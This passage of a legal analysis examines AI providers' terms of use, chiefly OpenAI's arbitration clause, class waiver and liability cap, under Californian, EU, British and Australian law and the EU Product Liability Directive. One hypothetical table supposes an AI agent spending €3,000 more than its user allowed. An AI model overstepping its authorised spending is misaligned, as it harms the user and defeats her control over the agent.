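
Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Class Defense Blog's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Arbitration Agreement Adopting New Era's Mass Arbitration Rules* (2024), written from the defence side, argues that the decision is narrow and depends on New Era's unusual rules. Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Nixes Live Nation's 'Unconscionable' Arbitration Agreement* notes that courts keep disapproving of certain batching and test-case provisions. The narrow reading seems closer to how courts treat ordinary clauses. In *Christensen v. StubHub, Inc*, a judge in the Western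 District of Washington sent a StubHub customer to arbitration although she argued that the agreement was unenforceable.

### OpenAI's dispute terms, clause by clause

No court seems to have decided whether OpenAI's dispute terms are unconscionable, so any answer is a prediction based on other companies' cases. *Heckman* is the obvious comparison, though MSK's *Heckman v. Live Nation* describes terms considerably worse for users than those OpenAI has used since January 2026.

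| Question | Ticketmaster | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happens to many similar claims? | A few test cases decide the rest | Batches of up to 50, with one arbitrator and one hearing each |
| Who decides whether the arbitration terms are enforceable? | The arbitrator | Courts in San Francisco |
| Can the company change the terms? | Yes, without notice | Yes, with 30 days' notice if a change materially harms users |
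| Do the terms cover older claims? | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's users can opt out of arbitration through an online form within 30 days of opening an account, or within 30 days of any update to the arbitration terms. Federal courts applying California law have often held that a real chance to opt out removes any procedural unconscionability. That would defeat a user's challenge, since the user has to prove both procedural and substantive unconscionability. California's supreme court was more sceptical in *Gentry v. Superior Court* (2007), where an employer had given its staff a one-sided account of arbitration before they chose. A user could also argue that very few people know about the 30-day limit.

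The wording of OpenAI's opt-out covers arbitration but not the class waiver. Newman and Sawicki found only one product, Tavus, whose class waiver lets users opt out. Someone who opted out of arbitration with OpenAI might therefore reach court with the class waiver still in her contract. The waiver would be much weaker there, because OpenAI could not rely on *Concepcion* without an arbitration agreement, and she could use *Discover Bank* if it covered her kind of claim.

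**Small claims court.** Either side can take an individual dispute to small claims court, where Californians can claim up to $12,500 without a lawyer. This counts strongly in OpenAI's favour because it gives a subscriber with a billing complaint a cheap public forum near home. It does the same for the photographer if she claims only the $240 that OpenAI's liability cap allows for her flood claim. It helps her much less if she wants the full $50,000, which is above the small claims limit.

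Under OpenAI's terms, if the same or similar lawyers file at least 25 similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company groups them in batches of up to 50. A thousand users' claims would become 20 cases, and OpenAI would pay 20 sets of fees instead of 1,000. A decision in one batch does not bind the next, which avoids the main fault of the arbitration rules in *Heckman*. The terms also do not make later batches wait for earlier ones to finish. In *MacClelland v. Cellco Partnership* (2022), a federal judge in California rejected a Verizon clause that let similar claims proceed only ten at a time, partly because some customers could have waited for many years.

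The batches may still cause OpenAI trouble under the second part of *Heckman*. Because a single hearing for 50 users is not arbitration between one customer and one company, a user could argue that it falls outside *Concepcion* and that California's rule against class waivers applies again. OpenAI would answer that a batch contains only people who filed claims themselves, whereas a class action includes people who may never have heard of it. As a fallback, OpenAI's terms send users to individual arbitration if a court rejects the batch procedure.

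OpenAI's class waiver bans class actions, class arbitration and "representative" proceedings. A user may still ask a court for a *public injunction*, an order that protects the public from an unlawful practice, after arbitrating all other claims. This exception is prudent because California does not let companies make consumers give up the right to seek public injunctions altogether.

If a court struck down the class action waiver and allowed a class action, OpenAI's whole dispute section would become unenforceable, including the arbitration clause. OpenAI has a good reason to give up arbitration in that case. A class action could be equally expensive in court or in arbitration, but OpenAI could appeal a court's ruling, while it would have almost no way to correct an arbitrator's mistake.

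Some details also favour enforcement. OpenAI pauses the legal deadline for suing while the two sides spend up to 60 days trying to settle, and it seeks its lawyers' fees only for frivolous claims. Hearings take place by video where possible. However, either side can go straight to court for an order stopping misuse of the service or infringement of intellectual property, an exception that a provider is much more likely to need. Newman and Sawicki found that 28 contracts keep intellectual property disputes out of arbitration, a feature Boyack did not report in other industries. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar exception in *Tompkins v. 23andMe* (2016), so OpenAI's exception probably would not make the agreement unenforceable.

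A court would probably enforce OpenAI's arbitration clause and class waiver against an adult who validly accepted them. The batch procedure is the most vulnerable part. Two proposed class actions could test these terms. One, filed in May 2026, alleges that OpenAI let third parties collect what users typed into ChatGPT. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?* puts the statutory damages at $5,000 per violation and cites the plaintiff's estimate of a class of millions. With a million members and one violation each, the claim would be worth $5 billion, but if a court enforces the terms, OpenAI would face one user asking for $5,000. In the other, four paying users sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, claiming that an AI slowdown harms subscribers, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*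 (2026).

### The liability cap under the same test

OpenAI's liability cap, the greater of $100 or a year's payments, is easier to challenge than the arbitration clause. Users cannot opt out of the cap, and federal arbitration law does not protect it, so California can apply its ordinary standard of fairness. The cap is also one-sided because it limits OpenAI's liability but not the user's. Most other AI contracts also have a cap, so a user who objected would struggle to find a comparable product without one.

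OpenAI would reply that it prints the liability cap in capital letters, that such limits are normal business practice, and that a chatbot's risks are hard to price. In *Lewis v. YouTube* (2015), a California appeal court applied a liability clause in a free service's terms and denied damages to a user whose videos YouTube had removed.

*Lhotka v. Geographic Expeditions* (2010) suggests a different result for physical harm. After a climber died on Kilimanjaro, his mother sued the tour company, whose contract required arbitration and limited any recovery to the price of the trip. A California appeal court found the arbitration agreement unconscionable, partly because of that limit, and let her case proceed in court. OpenAI's cap uses much the same formula, so a court would probably not enforce it if a user died or was seriously injured because of the service. No court seems to have ruled on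 this either. OpenAI would be more likely to win in the case of the photographer's ruined cameras.

It is unclear who would decide whether the cap is fair. Under the terms, an arbitrator resolves disputes, but San Francisco courts decide "any Dispute about enforceability". A user could argue that this phrase covers the cap. OpenAI could argue that it covers only the arbitration terms, which would leave the cap's fairness to a private arbitrator.

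The cap and the class waiver also reinforce each other. A user who can recover at most $240 has little reason to bring a claim alone, and the waiver prevents 100,000 such users from suing together for $24 million.

### Microsoft's attempt to use OpenAI's terms

A provider's business partner may also try to use the arbitration clause. ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that a secret agreement forced OpenAI to buy computing power only from Microsoft and inflated ChatGPT's prices. Their complaint, *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), claims those prices reached 100 to 200 times competitors' prices for the same amount of text. Microsoft said OpenAI alone set the prices.

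Microsoft asked for arbitration under the OpenAI terms the subscribers had accepted. It relied on *equitable estoppel*, a doctrine that stops people from basing a claim on a contract while avoiding its arbitration clause, even when the defendant never signed the contract. TechRadar's *'A secret agreement'* reports the subscribers' reply that they had never agreed to arbitrate with Microsoft. At the April 2026 hearing, Judge P. Casey Pitts accepted that there might be some "overlap" but doubted that he needed to consider the OpenAI agreement at all.

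Pitts later refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the subscribers' antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. His questions at the hearing suggest he refused arbitration because the subscribers based their case on Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and did not need ChatGPT's terms of use to prove it. If so, he decided who can use the arbitration clause and left open whether it is fair.

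Other outsiders have succeeded in compelling arbitration. In the Northern District of California's *L.W.A. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2025), LinkedIn did so under the terms of Noom, a website that used its tracking tool. Amplitude, a data company, did so under DoorDash's terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *DoorDash Consumers Must Arbitrate Amplitude Data Privacy Claims* (2025). In both cases, the outsider allegedly collected data while people were using the other company's service, a closer connection than a deal over computing power.

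OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by adding suppliers to its arbitration clause. In its current terms, the section limiting liability also protects suppliers, but the arbitration clause mentions only "you and OpenAI". The change would give a company in Microsoft's position a much better argument for requiring future users to arbitrate.

### Does arbitration stunt the law on AI?

American law on new technology develops largely through lawsuits. Judges publish their reasons, other judges follow or reject them, and legislators sometimes respond with new statutes. An arbitrator's decision binds only the parties to the dispute. In the survey, 12 of the contracts combine arbitration with a duty to keep proceedings confidential. Newman and Sawicki argue that AI terms can therefore stop courts from working out how old laws apply to AI. They also think legislators may miss problems that never appear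 in a public judgment. Their example of legislators responding to courts is the Clayton Act of 1914, an antitrust statute that Congress passed after court decisions it disliked.

Newman and Sawicki's main example is three start-ups, Character AI, Inflection AI and Adept AI, that stopped developing their own foundation models soon after each made a deal with Google, Microsoft or Amazon. If the deals illegally reduced competition, somebody would have to sue. Newman and Sawicki point out that the start-ups profited from the deals, federal agencies have not acted and the states are short of money. That leaves users, but all three start-ups' terms require them to arbitrate disputes and waive class actions.

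The Microsoft case weakens this example somewhat, because it shows that users can sometimes take a large company to court over its deal with an AI developer, whatever they agreed with the developer. The users lost, but the court ruled publicly on their antitrust theory. Many other AI disputes are also in court, including the suicide cases against OpenAI and copyright claims by people who never accepted any terms. The argument is much stronger for wrong answers, bad billing and misuse of chats, where the injured person is usually a user with a small claim and where ordinary users most need to know the law.

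Arbitration's defenders say it is cheaper and faster than court. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Private Power Public Harm* (2025) makes this case for individual arbitration and criticises mass claims. The institute is part of the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents the businesses that write these clauses, but its argument has some force. A user with a $20,000 claim against OpenAI may be better off with a short video hearing than with years of litigation. Someone with a $20 claim is unlikely to file at all, and so doesn't benefit. Companies also weaken the argument when they praise individual arbitration but object to the cost once thousands of people use it.

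Low prices depend partly on competition between arbitration companies, but the business that writes the contract chooses which one to use. The American Arbitration Association's rules appear in 21 of the surveyed AI contracts, more than any other organisation's. A proposed class action accuses the association of illegally monopolising consumer arbitration, and in April 2026 a federal court in Arizona let the case go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Arbitration Organization Must Contend With Antitrust Suit* (2026). Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed* reports that the association has since asked again for dismissal, arguing that the consumers want to hold it liable for contracts it never entered into.

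### Why the doctrine helps few users

Unconscionability lets judges refuse to enforce the worst terms, but only one contract at a time. *Heckman* did not remove any clause from an AI provider's terms. Another company can drop the features the court objected to and keep its class waiver, and courts outside the Ninth Circuit need not follow the decision.

The doctrine also gives companies little reason to write fair terms. When a court finds a clause unconscionable, it usually strikes only the unfair part, and only for the person who challenged it. The provider owes no penalty for having used the clause on everyone else. If it expects few challenges, a harsh term may be worth including even when its own lawyers doubt that a court would enforce it.

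Courts normally consider whether a liability cap is valid only after something has gone wrong and someone has sued. The photographer could not easily find out in advance whether the $240 cap was valid, and after the flood she would have to risk legal fees to do so. A user who assumed the cap was valid would have no reason to challenge it.

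## Unfair-terms law in Europe, Britain and Australia

In the EU, a consumer organisation can ask a court to ban a clause such as OpenAI's liability cap before any customer has lost money. If a customer does sue, the judge may have to question the clause even if neither side has mentioned it. Both rules come from the EU's *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993), which member states had to write into national law by the end of 1994. Britain has kept its version since leaving the EU, and Australia has a similar law backed by large fines.

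### The European test

The directive applies to terms that the consumer did not negotiate individually. This always includes terms that the company wrote in advance and the consumer could not influence. Chatbot terms easily meet this condition. A company that claims to have negotiated a standard term has to prove it. A non-negotiated term is unfair if it conflicts with good faith and harms the consumer by creating a "significant imbalance" between the two sides' rights and obligations under the contract.

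That test is vague, but the EU's Court of Justice gave judges a method for applying it in *Aziz* (2013), the case of a borrower in Spain who had lost his home. A judge decides whether there is an imbalance by comparing the term with the national law that would apply without it. Rakoff's 1983 proposal for American courts also treated the ordinary law as the starting point. The judge then decides whether the company acted in good faith by asking whether a company dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations.

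An annex lists 17 kinds of terms that may be unfair. They include limits on liability for a consumer's death or injury, clauses that let the company change the contract without a valid reason stated in it, and clauses that keep consumers out of court, particularly through certain kinds of compulsory arbitration. The list is only indicative, so a court can uphold a listed term or reject an unlisted one. Member states can be stricter, and under the Irish statute reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Unfair Terms Issues*, some terms are always unfair, including certain arbitration clauses.

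Companies must also write their terms in plain, intelligible language, and courts resolve doubts about the meaning in the consumer's favour. Judges may not review the price or the definition of what the company is selling for fairness if the contract states them plainly. A subscriber therefore can't challenge a plainly stated price of €20 a month for a chatbot as too high. But under the directive's preamble, judges may consider the price when they assess other terms, so a provider could argue that a low liability cap is fairer on a free plan than on a paid one.

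The directive protects only people acting outside their trade, business or profession. According to *Unfair Terms* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its case law, a company isn't a consumer even when it orders drinks machines solely for its staff. If the photographer lived in Paris and earned her living with the cameras, she would probably fall outside the directive too, although an amateur with the same cameras would be protected.

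### Who has to raise the objection

American judges normally consider unconscionability only if a party argues it. European judges have to raise unfairness themselves, "even when the consumer has not asked for such control" (Józon, 2023, *The ‘Ex Officio’ Doctrine of the CJEU Revisited*).

Judges' duty to raise unfair contract terms, even when the consumer has not, grew out of *Océano Grupo* (2000). Spanish consumers had bought encyclopaedias on credit under contracts that sent all disputes to courts in Barcelona, where none of them lived. The Court of Justice allowed judges to raise the unfairness of such a clause themselves, because consumers may not know their rights or may be unable to afford a lawyer. It later required judges to do so whenever they have the facts and law needed to assess the clause.

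The duty still applies after arbitration. In *Mostaza Claro* (2006), a Spanish mobile phone customer took part in an arbitration without objecting to the clause that required it, lost, and then challenged the award in court. The Court of Justice held that the national court had to annul the award if the clause was unfair, even though the customer had first objected to it after the arbitration. An American court would probably have treated her participation as consent.

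In *Lintner*, a dispute over a Hungarian bank loan, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that judges must examine unchallenged terms only if they are connected to the subject of the dispute. If a ChatGPT subscriber sued over a price rise, the judge would have to consider the clause on price changes but could ignore the one on ownership of outputs.

| Question | Unconscionability in California | The EU directive |
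| --- | --- | --- |
| Who raises unfairness? | The user | The consumer, the judge or a consumer organisation |
| Must the user show an unfair process? | Yes, though a standard form usually shows a little | No |
| When does a court decide? | Usually after a dispute | After a dispute, or in a separate case about the standard terms |
| What happens to the term? | The court drops it, narrows it or refuses to enforce the agreement | It does not bind the consumer, and the court may not narrow it |

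EU law bars courts from narrowing an unfair term to make it enforceable. The Court of Justice adopted this rule in *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), reasoning that companies would risk little by overreaching if judges cut each term back to the legal maximum. A provider whose $100 liability cap was found unfair would therefore normally be left with no cap.

National authorities can also fine companies. In coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in the countries concerned. But member states may restrict fines to terms that their law always treats as unfair and to terms that a company keeps using after a final ruling against them. A provider may therefore face no fine the first time it uses a new clause that might be unfair.

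### The case against AI terms

Pandit and colleagues argue that the contracts of the six chatbots they studied contain potentially unfair terms. They explain on their project's website that they say "potentially" because an authority has to decide each case. Some of their objections are much stronger than others.

They found that none of the six contracts clearly described the service's features or set a quality standard, so a consumer could not easily show that the service had fallen short. They linked this to two items in the annex, one on limiting consumers' rights after poor performance and one on letting a company decide whether its own service meets the contract.

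This argument has two weaknesses. The annex covers terms "inappropriately excluding or limiting" a consumer's rights, but Pandit and colleagues leave out "inappropriately" when they quote it. A contract that does not mention quality also takes no right away, because the quality standard in EU law on digital services then applies. An "as is" clause is more open to challenge because it is meant to remove that standard.

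Pandit and colleagues report "as is" clauses in every contract except Google's. However, OpenAI's main European terms have no such clause for consumers and instead promise reasonable skill and care. OpenAI's *Terms of Use and Privacy Policy updates* dates that promise to February 2024, well before the study. Pandit and colleagues may have found the clause in one of the other documents that make up the contract.

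A provider could defend a disclaimer by arguing that it describes the product and so falls within the exception for the main subject matter. A court might accept this for a plain statement that ChatGPT's answers may be wrong. The argument is weak for a clause denying liability, because that clause deals with what happens when the service fails. A provider that hasn't clearly described its service would also struggle to argue that the disclaimer defines the service.

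The objection to unannounced changes is stronger. Replacing the underlying model can change what a subscriber gets far more than a new clause would. The annex allows a company to change the terms of an open-ended contract if it gives reasonable notice and the consumer is free to leave. It has no matching exception for changes to the service, which need a valid reason. A safety fix would surely qualify, but quietly moving paying subscribers to a cheaper model might not.

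Pandit and colleagues also think it unfair to make users responsible for outputs they cannot fully control. Under *Aziz*, the strength of this objection depends on what the law would be without the clause. Someone who prints an infringing picture on birthday cards is liable to the artist anyway, so a clause making her "responsible" for it may change little. A clause requiring her to reimburse the provider would change a great deal, but OpenAI's European terms require an indemnity only from businesses and organisations.

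They see another imbalance: providers train on users' chats, while most forbid users to train models on outputs. OpenAI bans this only for models that compete with its own. Few consumers want to build such a model, so it would be hard to call the detriment significant.

Their most convincing complaint is about phrases such as "to the extent permitted by law". A consumer has to research her own country's law to find out what such a clause means, and if she takes it at face value she may give up rights she has. None of the directive's exceptions covers unclear drafting, and German courts have long rejected similar wording in standard terms.

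DeepSeek's terms are easier to challenge than the other providers' because they applied only Chinese law, wherever the user lived. Under the directive, consumers keep their protection even if a company chooses the law of a non-EU country, as long as the contract is closely connected with the EU. In a 2016 case about Amazon's terms, the Court of Justice also held that a choice-of-law clause is unfair if it misleads consumers into thinking that no other law protects them. DeepSeek could cite a general statement in its terms that they do not affect consumer rights, but that statement may be too vague to correct the impression.

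Pandit and colleagues have sent their preliminary findings to the European Commission for its planned Digital Fairness Act, which they expect to update EU consumer law significantly. They want policymakers to treat more terms and practices as unfair, and they suggest new rights over training opt-outs and the use of outputs.

### OpenAI's American and European terms

OpenAI's two consumer contracts share most of their wording, so the differences are easy to find. The European column below covers only consumers, because an addendum restores several American clauses for commercial users of ChatGPT.

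| Subject | American terms | European terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disputes | Arbitration unless the user opts out, and no class actions | Local courts, with no arbitration clause or class waiver |
| Liability | Capped at $100 or a year's payments, whichever is greater | No fixed cap |
| Harmful changes | 30 days' notice of changes to the terms | 30 days' notice, and changes apply only in future |
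| Invalid clauses | Enforced as far as the law permits | The other clauses stay in force |
| New subscriptions | No refund unless the law requires one | 14 days to cancel for a partial refund |

OpenAI gave up little by leaving arbitration out of its European terms. The annex lists such clauses among those that may be unfair, and after *Mostaza Claro* the company could not count on an award being upheld, even if the consumer had taken part in the arbitration without objecting to the clause.

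Under an oddly drafted clause in its European terms, OpenAI accepts responsibility for a loss, if it has acted with professional diligence, only if it caused the loss by breaching the terms or the loss was reasonably foreseeable when the user agreed to them. Suppose an amateur photographer in Paris loses €50,000 worth of cameras after ChatGPT misreads her home insurance policy. Her claim is not capped, so in principle she could recover the full amount. But she would still have to show that OpenAI had broken a promise or a legal duty. One wrong answer is weak evidence of that, especially since the European terms include a warning that outputs may be inaccurate.

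The European wording seems to promise notice of harmful changes to the service as well as to the terms. If so, Pandit and colleagues' finding that all six services could change without notice is too broad for ChatGPT. However, both contracts list reasons for changes only as examples, and one example is "Changes we make in the usual course of developing our Services." That would cover almost any change, so it is doubtful whether it satisfies a rule that requires a valid reason.

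OpenAI seems to adapt its terms where the law is specific. European law gives online buyers 14 days to withdraw, and OpenAI's European terms include that period. Another clause tells only British users that they may be able to sue for breach of contract over certain actions against their content or account. It closely resembles a notice that Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires from some online services. The directive offers only its general test for OpenAI's rights to use chats, the user's duty to check outputs and the ban on training competing models, and OpenAI used almost the same words for these in both versions.

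The business addendum also suggests that OpenAI was responding to consumer law rather than competing for European customers. But the comparison covers only one company, and DeepSeek's terms show that others adapt less. Nor can it show that the European version is lawful, or that a European who complains about a bad answer gets more money than an American. The European text may also be older, since it refers users to an EU online dispute platform that closed in July 2025, while the American text took effect in January 2026.

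### The British statute

Part 2 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 implements the directive in Britain for consumer contracts made since 1 October 2015, according to Henderson Chambers' *European Commission Guidance* (2019). The Act uses the same test of good faith and significant imbalance, and judges must consider fairness even if nobody raises it.

Parliament made the British rules stricter than the directive in several ways. They cover terms that the consumer negotiated as well as standard ones. A term about price or the main subject is exempt from review only if it is prominent as well as plain, so a company can't rely on a clearly worded sentence buried in a long document. A company can't exclude or limit its liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence. If OpenAI's negligence injured a British user, a $100 cap on liability would fail, and a court wouldn't need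 to decide whether the cap created an imbalance between the parties.

Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law, including the rules on unfair terms, and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Before then, the authority had to ask a court to stop a company from using unfair terms.

### Australia's fines

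Under Australian law, a standard term is unfair if it causes a significant imbalance, would harm the customer if the company relied on it, and is not reasonably necessary to protect the company's legitimate interests. The company has to prove that the term is necessary. The law has no separate test of good faith. As in Europe, it exempts the main subject of the contract and the price stated at the outset.

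Until November 2023, an unfair term in an Australian standard contract was void, but the company could not be fined for using it. Now a company breaks the law by proposing such a term, even if it never relies on it, and each unfair term is a separate breach. The maximum fine for a company is A$50 million or three times the benefit it gained, whichever is greater. If a court can't determine the benefit, the maximum is A$50 million or 30% of the company's turnover during the breach, whichever is greater.

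Providers do not always adapt their contracts to mandatory rules. In Australia, the threat of large fines has not been enough by itself to get users a contract written for local law. OpenAI gives Australians the American contract, including the arbitration clause, the class waiver and the $100 cap. Its concessions to local law are general, such as a statement that some countries do not allow certain disclaimers and limits, and none mentions Australia.

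OpenAI's class waiver looks particularly open to challenge. In *Karpik v Carnival* (2023), passengers brought a class action over a COVID-19 outbreak on the cruise ship *Ruby Princess*. Carnival tried to exclude a Canadian passenger by relying on a class waiver in its American standard terms. The High Court of Australia held that the waiver was unfair and void, and that Australian law protected him even though he had not made his contract in Australia. The ruling did not depend on an arbitration clause, so OpenAI could still argue that its waiver should be enforced as part of an agreement to arbitrate.

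In October 2025, Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft for allegedly misleading customers, not over unfair terms. It alleged that when Microsoft added Copilot to Microsoft 365 and raised the price, the company misled some 2.7 million subscribers by hiding the option of keeping the old plan without Copilot.

### What business customers get

Australia's rules also protect businesses with fewer than 100 employees or less than A$10 million in annual turnover. An Australian garden centre of that size could therefore challenge the uncapped indemnity it owes OpenAI, but a French one could not use the EU directive to do so.

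The EU's Data Act gives businesses narrower protection. It covers terms that one business imposes on another about data access, data use and liability for breaking data-related obligations. The rules apply to contracts made after 12 September 2025, and companies have until 2027 to adapt some older, long-running ones, according to William Fry's *Data Act Deep Dive Part 4*.

A term is unfair under the Act if its use grossly deviates from good commercial practice, contrary to good faith and fair dealing. This test is harder to meet than one of significant imbalance. Some terms are always unfair, such as those that exclude liability for gross negligence. Others are presumed unfair, including those that let a company use the other party's data in a way that seriously harms that party's legitimate interests.

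A customer can use the Data Act's rules on unfair terms only if it tried to negotiate the term and failed. A firm that clicked "accept" without requesting a change may have no claim, so it helps to request one by email and keep the provider's refusal. The parties cannot contract out of the rules, but OpenAI's addendum for commercial users chooses California law, and a court might first have to decide whether the Data Act applies despite that choice.

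The consultant in Dublin might use the Act to challenge a term that let OpenAI train on her client's secret plan. OpenAI would answer that she could have switched training off, and that option makes it harder to call the term a gross departure from good practice.

The Act is less useful against liability caps. Most caps in the contracts that Michels and colleagues surveyed are "tiny", according to Marks & Clerk. A business could challenge a cap that protected a provider after it leaked the business's data through gross negligence, but the same cap would probably remain binding if the business lost money because a chatbot gave it a wrong answer.

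## Laws that override the contract

Under the EU's unfair-terms rules and its Data Act, judges test each clause against a general standard. Legislatures also have four ways to decide in advance what a provider's terms may do.

| Method | Effect on the contract | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Void a clause | Nobody can enforce it | A 2016 federal act voids standard terms that stop Americans from posting reviews |
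| Create a right that nobody can waive | The clause stays but does not affect that right | The EU's new product liability rules |
| Penalise the use of a clause | The company can owe money for including it | Australia's fines for unfair terms |
| Require a clause | The company has to include it | California's rules on marking AI-generated images |

Voiding a clause can have a very different effect from creating a right that customers cannot waive. If a statute voided liability caps, no customer would be bound by them. If it only protected a right to compensation for injury, a company could not enforce its cap against an injured customer but could still enforce it against a customer who had lost only money.

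Neither method removes the clause from the written terms. Newman and Sawicki recommend penalties partly because users may still believe a void clause applies. New Jersey has had such a penalty since 1981. Consumers can claim at least $100, plus legal fees, from a business whose contract contains a term that violates their established rights. But in 2018 the state's supreme court held that the term must have harmed the consumer in some way, which makes the law less effective against clauses that nobody has yet relied on.

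When a legislature requires a clause in a provider's terms, it works through the private contract rather than overriding it. The terms then apply a public rule to people the state would find hard to reach directly.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Both sets of rules make manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and neither lets them exclude this liability by contract. The main change for AI is that the new directive expressly covers software. Lawyers had long disputed whether the old rules did.

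The preamble to the European Union directive *Liability for defective products* (2024) lists AI systems as an example of software and treats their developers as manufacturers, whether the software runs on the user's own device or in the cloud. The directive also covers free products that a company supplies as part of its business, so using a free chatbot account does not rule out a claim. Open-source software is excluded if its developer supplies it non-commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

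Any individual who suffers a covered loss can claim, including a bystander who never accepted the terms. Companies cannot claim for their own losses. The table applies these rules to the photographer from the earlier examples, assuming she lives in the EU and a defect in the AI product caused each loss.

| Her loss | Covered by the directive? |
| --- | --- |
| A physical injury | Yes |
| A medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
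| An AI agent deletes her family photos | Yes, unless she can restore them at no cost |
| The agent deletes photos she took for a client | No, because she uses them professionally |
| The agent spends €3,000 more than she allowed | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| The provider leaks her chats | No, though data protection law may give her a claim |

The directive treats property and data differently when they have mixed uses, which is slightly odd. Damage to a laptop used for both work and family is covered, because the directive excludes only property used exclusively for professional purposes. But it excludes data with any professional use, so a photo archive used for both is not covered. The legislators explain that they excluded such data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

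Where the directive applies, a contract cannot limit or exclude liability to the injured person, and national law cannot cap it. The new rules also remove the €500 that injured people previously had to bear when claiming for damaged property, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

### Which models the new rules cover

The directive applies only to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still apply to older ones. If a model released in November 2026 injured someone in 2027, the old rules would probably apply, and the injured person would first have to persuade a court that those rules cover software.

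It is less clear what happens when a provider replaces the model inside an existing service. A software update counts as a new product if it is a "substantial modification". Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, the update must meet two conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment.
- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

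A provider could argue that it always planned to replace its models, so a new one was foreseen. The injured person could reply that each model is a separate product. The injured person's view seems better when the provider names, prices and sells access to a model separately, but courts will have to decide.

### An injury caused by a chatbot

Suppose the photographer lives in Berlin and uses a ChatGPT model that OpenAI releases in January 2027. She describes chest pain and breathlessness to ChatGPT and gets the advice to rest. She delays seeing a doctor, has a pulmonary embolism and loses €50,000 in earnings. She uses ChatGPT for work, so the liability cap in OpenAI's commercial addendum applies to her.

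The directive covers injury to any person, so her profession does not matter. Her health insurer could also claim if it pays for her treatment and German law then passes her right to the insurer. It is harder to say whether her complaint is about a product, because the preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, and OpenAI would argue that a chatbot's answer is information.

The EU Court of Justice's ruling in *KRONE-Verlag* (2021) would help OpenAI. A newspaper column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and an Austrian reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held, under the 1985 rules, that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

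The photographer's best reply is that no person wrote the answer she received; the software generated it while running, and the preamble states that software can cause damage "through its execution". It adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Her case would be stronger if she challenged the design, for example a failure to recognise symptoms of an emergency, rather than one false sentence. The Florida judge in the Character.AI case similarly distinguished an app's design from the ideas in its conversations.

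If ChatGPT is the product, she must show that it lacked the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. OpenAI could argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, and a court would consider its warnings as part of how it presented the product. But warnings alone cannot make a defective product safe. A court must also consider foreseeable misuse, including the predictable behaviour of children. That would make it harder for a provider to rely on a teenager's breach of its age rules, as OpenAI did in its answer to the Raine family.

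The rules on proof make her case easier. Once her claim is plausible, she can ask the court to order OpenAI to disclose evidence, and if OpenAI refuses, the court presumes a defect. If the technology still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes a defect, or its causal link to her injury, once she shows that it is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works. OpenAI can rebut either presumption.

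A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. That defence looks weak for invented medical advice, because chatbots are widely known to produce it. OpenAI would have a better argument if ChatGPT had clearly told her to call a doctor and she had ignored the advice, because a court may reduce compensation when the injured person was also at fault.

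If she wins, the cap has no effect and she can recover the full €50,000. The addendum's choice of California law should not stop her either. For injury claims, EU law lets businesses choose the governing law in advance only through a freely negotiated agreement, and she accepted a standard form.

### A purely financial loss

The photographer's flood claim would be much weaker. The flood destroyed her cameras, while ChatGPT's misreading of her policy cost her an insurance payment, a purely financial loss that the directive doesn't cover. The directive also excludes property used only for work, which would rule out the cameras if she used them only for that. She therefore can't recover under the directive, and OpenAI's liability cap applies as far as national contract law allows.

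AI agents could make this gap more important, because an agent with access to a bank account can lose money without injuring anyone. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive would not shift those losses to the bank.

Limiting the directive to injury, property and private data is defensible, because the financial losses a chatbot can cause are hard to price. But the users most likely to suffer such losses still have to rely on the contract and, if they count as consumers, on unfair-terms law.

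### When a business builds on the model

A company that puts its own name on an AI product is a manufacturer under the directive, even if another company built the model. Suppose a small travel agency offers a chatbot built on OpenAI's API, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice to a passenger with a heart condition. The passenger can claim full compensation from the agency or, if the underlying model was defective, from OpenAI.

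The ban on contractual limits protects only the injured person. After paying the passenger, OpenAI could still try to recover the money under the agency's uncapped indemnity. If the agency paid first, it would have to seek repayment under national law, and OpenAI would invoke the liability cap in their contract. The agency could therefore end up paying for harm caused by a model it did not build and could not inspect. The directive expressly allows small software firms to agree that a manufacturer using their component will not seek repayment from them, but it does not address the same agreement with a company of OpenAI's size.

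If a provider is based outside the EU, its EU importer is liable alongside it. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary might count as an importer. DeepSeek has no establishment in the EU, so an injured user might win a case against it and still find it hard to collect damages.

### Which countries are ready

An EU directive generally does not bind private companies until a member state writes it into national law. If a state misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. An injured person may also be able to sue the state, but neither option is as good as a clear claim against the provider.

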